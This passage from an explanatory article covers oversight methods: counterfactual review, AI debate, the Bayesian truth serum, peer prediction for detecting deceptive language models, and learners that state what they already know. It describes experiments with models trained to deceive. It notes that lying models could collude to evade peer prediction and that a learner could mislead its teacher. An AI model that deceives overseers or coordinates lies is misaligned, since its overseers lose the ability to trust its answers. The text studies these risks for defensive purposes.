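The manager's answer adds information when it draws on something the assistant doesn't have, such as a phone call to the supplier.

Suppose again that 5% of payments are unsound. The manager who approves 95% at random tells the assistant nothing about which payments are sound. If this manager starts phoning suppliers, they might approve 99% of the sound payments and reject 90% of the unsound ones. The overall approval rate would only fall from 95% to 94.6%, so the answers would be almost as predictable as before, but each would now give the assistant an average of 0.205 bits of information about whether the payment is sound.

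Help for the manager has to come from a source other than the assistant's own account of the case. If the assistant writes a longer summary that still omits the changed account number, the manager has more to read but is no more likely to notice the fraud. Giving the manager direct access to the supplier file would help more.

Counterfactual oversight makes it easier to give the teacher more time for each answer. If the manager reviews one payment in 100 instead of every payment, each review can take 100 times as long without increasing the total review time. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* recommends using this time to reduce human error. The teacher could even be a group of people, since nobody has to wait for their answer before acting.

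The system would then predict a considered judgement instead of a quick one. Christiano suggests testing how well it does this. Researchers would record the circumstances of a decision, have people deliberate on it at length, and compare how well the system and a person deciding quickly predict the result. If the system predicts it better, Christiano thinks the case against automating such decisions becomes substantially weaker. However, the test treats the result of long deliberation as the right answer, which it may not be.

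Opposing arguments can reveal facts to the teacher that one side would leave out. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) lists debate among the methods proposed for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. In the payments example, a second assistant that scores a point whenever the manager rejects a payment would have a strong incentive to mention the new account number. The manager would then only need to check that number, which is much easier than searching for every possible fault.

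Debate depends on whether the two systems oppose each other and whether the manager can check what they say. If both systems overlook the account number, or both benefit when the manager approves the payment, debate doesn't help the manager. A skilled debater might also persuade the manager that a legitimate payment is fraudulent.

Giving the teacher better information is the most direct of these methods for reducing teacher error. It requires time, access to records, or a second system. It also makes earlier forecasts of the manager's answers less reliable, because a manager with new tools will decide some cases differently. The assistant therefore needs a new set of random checks.

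### Rewarding answers that exceed predictions

People sometimes give the answer that others expect instead of their own. For example, a company might ask its managers whether they checked the account number before their last approval. Only the managers know, and the company clearly hopes they will say yes. In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that gives people in this position a reason to be honest.

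Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then scores

log₂ (share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is the geometric mean. An answer that is exactly as common as people predicted scores zero, and an answer that is more common than predicted scores above zero.

Suppose every manager initially thinks that either 60% or 20% of managers skipped the check, with equal probability. A manager who skipped it treats this as a small piece of evidence about the others and, by Bayes' rule, raises the probability of the 60% case to 0.75 and predicts that 50% skipped the check. A manager who did check lowers that probability to one third and predicts that 33% skipped it. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

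| Managers who really skipped the check | Score for "I skipped it" | Score for "I checked" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.50 | −0.49 |
| 20% | −0.85 | +0.35 |

A manager who skipped the check expects 0.75 × 0.50 − 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.16 from admitting it and −0.28 from denying it. A manager who checked expects 0.07 from saying so and −0.40 from claiming otherwise. Both do best by telling the truth, even though the company doesn't know whether either of them checked.

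The proof that honesty is an equilibrium under the Bayesian Truth Serum assumes that people start from the same beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, that the group is large, and that everyone else answers honestly. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. People who give the same answer often make different predictions about how others will answer, and the scoring system also has equilibria in which people don't answer honestly.

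The researchers tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 that the researchers had made up. In one group, the third of people with the highest scores received $25 each, while in the other a random third did. People in the scored group claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up items but about as many of the real ones, even when the researchers also offered ten cents for every item a person claimed to recognise. They also spent longer on the survey, 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds, so some of the improvement may have come from greater care.

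The researchers had told the scored group that honesty would pay, and that alone might have made people more honest. But in another experiment the researchers paid people by score without explaining the system, and these people also claimed fewer made-up items as the survey went on.

The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, which may still be wrong. In some cases, its comparison of actual answers with predicted ones can correct a mistaken majority. Suppose 60% of managers approve a typical false invoice and 90% approve a typical sound one. Managers who know these rates but not which kind of invoice they have will predict an approval rate between 60% and 90%. If only 60% approve, rejections are more common than predicted, which suggests the invoice is false. This works only if some managers notice signs that an invoice is false. If they all use the same screening check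 and approve 95% of both kinds, the comparison can't distinguish false invoices from sound ones.

Qiu and colleagues apply a related method, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model scores the increase:

log₂ P(first answer | second answer) − log₂ P(first answer).

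If an answer raises the expert's probability for the other answers from 0.2 to 0.4, it scores one bit. If it leaves that probability unchanged, it scores zero. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it scores.

In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In separate tests of detecting deceptive models, ordinary judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

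Only one of the four models that supplied answers for the training experiment was told to deceive. If most of the models had given the same false answer, that answer would have been a good predictor of the others' answers and could have scored well. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium when their beliefs differ but the groups are large and varied. Their proofs don't cover models that coordinate their lies, which they leave as an open problem.

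Peer prediction also uses more computing time than an ordinary judge. Comparing two 8-billion-parameter models on 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on a GPU, while scoring one such model with a judge took 10 to 30 hours. With human teachers, both peer prediction and the truth serum need several people to answer the same question.

### Telling the teacher what the learner already knows

A teacher may keep giving predictable answers because they don't know what the learner already understands. If a manager explains the purchase-order rule on Monday and a colleague explains it again on Thursday, the assistant learns nothing the second time. A learner with second-order theory of mind can model what someone else believes about its own beliefs, so it can tell the colleague that it knows the rule and is unsure only about repeat orders.

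*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) expresses the problem in bits. A learner that chooses its own yes-or-no questions can expect at most one bit from each, because it doesn't know the answers. A teacher who knows the target can do better by choosing an example that rules out, say, three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which is worth two bits. But the teacher needs to know which possibilities remain. If the learner has narrowed 1,000 possibilities down to 250 and the teacher thinks all 1,000 are still open, the teacher's estimate is two bits out of date. The teacher would then expect a lesson that rules out the other 750 to provide two bits, when the learner would gain nothing from it.

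The learner corrects the teacher's picture of what it knows by making an understanding statement. This statement is consistent with everything the learner believes and rules out as many as it can of the possibilities that the teacher wrongly thinks the learner still considers open. In simulations, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature of the task to reach a set level of accuracy, compared with 0.8 when its teachers always knew what it knew. With four teachers who took turns and never saw one another's lessons, it needed 1.1 rounds per feature, and understanding statements reduced this to 0.95. A plain summary of the learner's beliefs, which didn't take into account what the teacher thought, helped on small tasks but not on tasks with 20 or more features.

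The effects on people were smaller. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 participants teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Understanding statements improved the robot's final knowledge by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person differences compared with no statements, and by 0.24 compared with plain summaries. When the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, understanding statements were better than no statements but not detectably better than plain summaries.

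*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) examines misunderstandings with a single teacher. People taught a program a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Teachers tend to keep showing examples that fit the rule and forget to rule out alternatives. When the program detected this, its feedback was something like "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape", along with another possibility it hadn't yet excluded. The 30 people in the analysis gave more informative examples with this feedback than with two versions that described only the program's own uncertainty. They also rated the feedback as more useful, but they didn't finish significantly faster or feel more confident, perhaps because the task was easy.

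The teachers in both studies knew the right answer, so the experiments couldn't show whether the method helps when the teacher is wrong. The method makes lessons less redundant, which helps the learner find out sooner what the teacher wants. It requires the teacher to read the learner's statements and the learner to model its teacher correctly.

A learner that models its teacher's beliefs about it could use that model to mislead the teacher. Mirenzi and Admoni's program can't do this deliberately, because its rule excludes any statement that contradicts the program's beliefs. A language model has no such built-in restriction, so its teacher needs another way to check what the learner claims to know, such as testing it on a few random cases.

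### Comparing the methods

| Method | Gap it narrows | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Prediction error | A steady supply of real answers | The teacher is wrong, or a rare case escapes the checks |
| Hiding or varying the judge's identity | Neither, but it limits tailoring | Lost context and larger tests | Writing style gives the judge away, or all judges share a blind spot |
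| Corrections and reasons | Prediction error, and they may reveal teacher error | More time for each answer | The reasons are false, or the teacher overlooked something |
| Time, tools and opposing arguments | Teacher error | Staff time, access to records or a second system | Nobody brings up the decisive fact |
| Truth serum and peer prediction | Teacher error due to dishonesty or carelessness | Several answers to each question | The respondents share a mistake or collude |
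| Second-order theory of mind | Prediction error | More for the teacher to read | The learner misjudges or misleads the teacher |
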